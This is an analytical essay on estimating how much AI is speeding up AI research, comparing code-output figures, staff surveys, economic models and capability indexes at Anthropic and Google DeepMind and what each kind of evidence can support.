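Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An independent group's judgment is worth more than a company's own, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

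This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold of exactly twice the earlier speed is hard to enforce when reasonable analyses of the same scores give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times that speed.

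### From lines of code to faster progress

Reports of AI's effect on research often give much larger numbers than two, partly because they measure different things.

| Quantity at Anthropic | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, spring 2026 | 8-fold |
| A researcher's total output, from coding help alone | about 2.5-fold |
| Employees' own estimates of their speed, October 2026 | 12-fold |
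| Rate of gain on Anthropic's internal index | 1.9-fold |

The researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) connects the first two rows, starting with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. If the researcher used to spend a share β of her time coding and now produces *M* times as much code, her total output rises by a factor of *M*^β. For example, if she spent half her time coding and now produces eight times as much code, her total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

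That model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly affects the result. If code is of little use without more planning, researchers will shift their time to planning, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast. The time they save raises their total output by a factor of about 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend most of their time coding, and the same increase implies that coding is only about five times as fast. Their total output then rises by a factor of about 2.9.

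The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is closer to 4.4-fold, and a researcher's output has only about doubled. People may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, speed of research = labor^0.55 × computation^0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of progress.

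Cotra works backward from doubled progress and gets a much higher figure. Improved algorithms are only one source of better models, so for progress to double, they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally in finding them, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten today because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Doubled progress could therefore mean that researchers are working 3.5 or 10 times as fast, depending on how AI progress is modeled, and nobody has measured enough of the quantities to choose between the two.

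Asking the researchers doesn't help much. Cotra finds the 12-fold figure surprisingly close to her estimate, but it comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The typical respondent in METR (2026), a survey of people who use AI tools, reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. When Anthropic reported that one model had made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered this very unlikely if it meant that the model was as useful as four hours of work for every hour on the clock,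 including meetings and thinking.

### Google DeepMind and shared measures

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

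The findings at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right, because the companies use different indexes, may use AI in different ways, and are each compared only with their own past. But the findings can't show which company is moving faster, for the same reason that OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses aren't comparable.

Anthropic has proposed that developers publish some common figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, September 17, 2026). It published its own figures as an example and plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

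The share of research done by AI would be useful to know, but it doesn't measure speed. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on a project instantly, while the remaining 20 percent takes people as long as before. The project then goes five times as fast. If AI does its 80 percent no faster than people did, its share is the same but the project doesn't speed up. Google DeepMind's report gives a real example of AI writing most of a company's code without a clear change in the pace of progress.

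### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | A claim it can support | A claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on many sound benchmarks | The new model is better | It is twice as good |
| Capabilities index | This year's gain was larger than last year's, if one accepts the index's curve and choice of tests | Capability is growing exponentially |
| Time horizon | Models can finish software tasks twice as long as they could a few months ago | Models are twice as intelligent |
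| Pretraining loss | Prediction error is falling faster than before | Finished models are improving faster by the same factor |
| Computation needed for a fixed score | The same result now takes half as much | The best model is twice as capable |
| Code output and staff surveys | People produce more code, or feel faster | AI research is speeding up by the same factor |

Some claims about size don't require an agreed scale. Lewis notes that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit for measuring either. For example, by most people's standards, the United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is much wider.

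The same approach works for AI when the plausible scales give the same answer. The time horizon grew more from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, whether measured in minutes or in doublings. For older models, which step was larger depends on the scale. The time horizon grew by 4.1 doublings but less than an hour from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by only 1.8 doublings but more than two and a half hours from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.

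Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale. If a time horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth accelerates when measured in minutes but not when measured in doublings. If the doublings come faster, progress is accelerating on both scales and on any other that gives later doublings at least as much weight as earlier ones. Someone who denies that progress has sped up since 2024 therefore has to argue that the later doublings were easier, as Lewis does, or that METR measured them badly.
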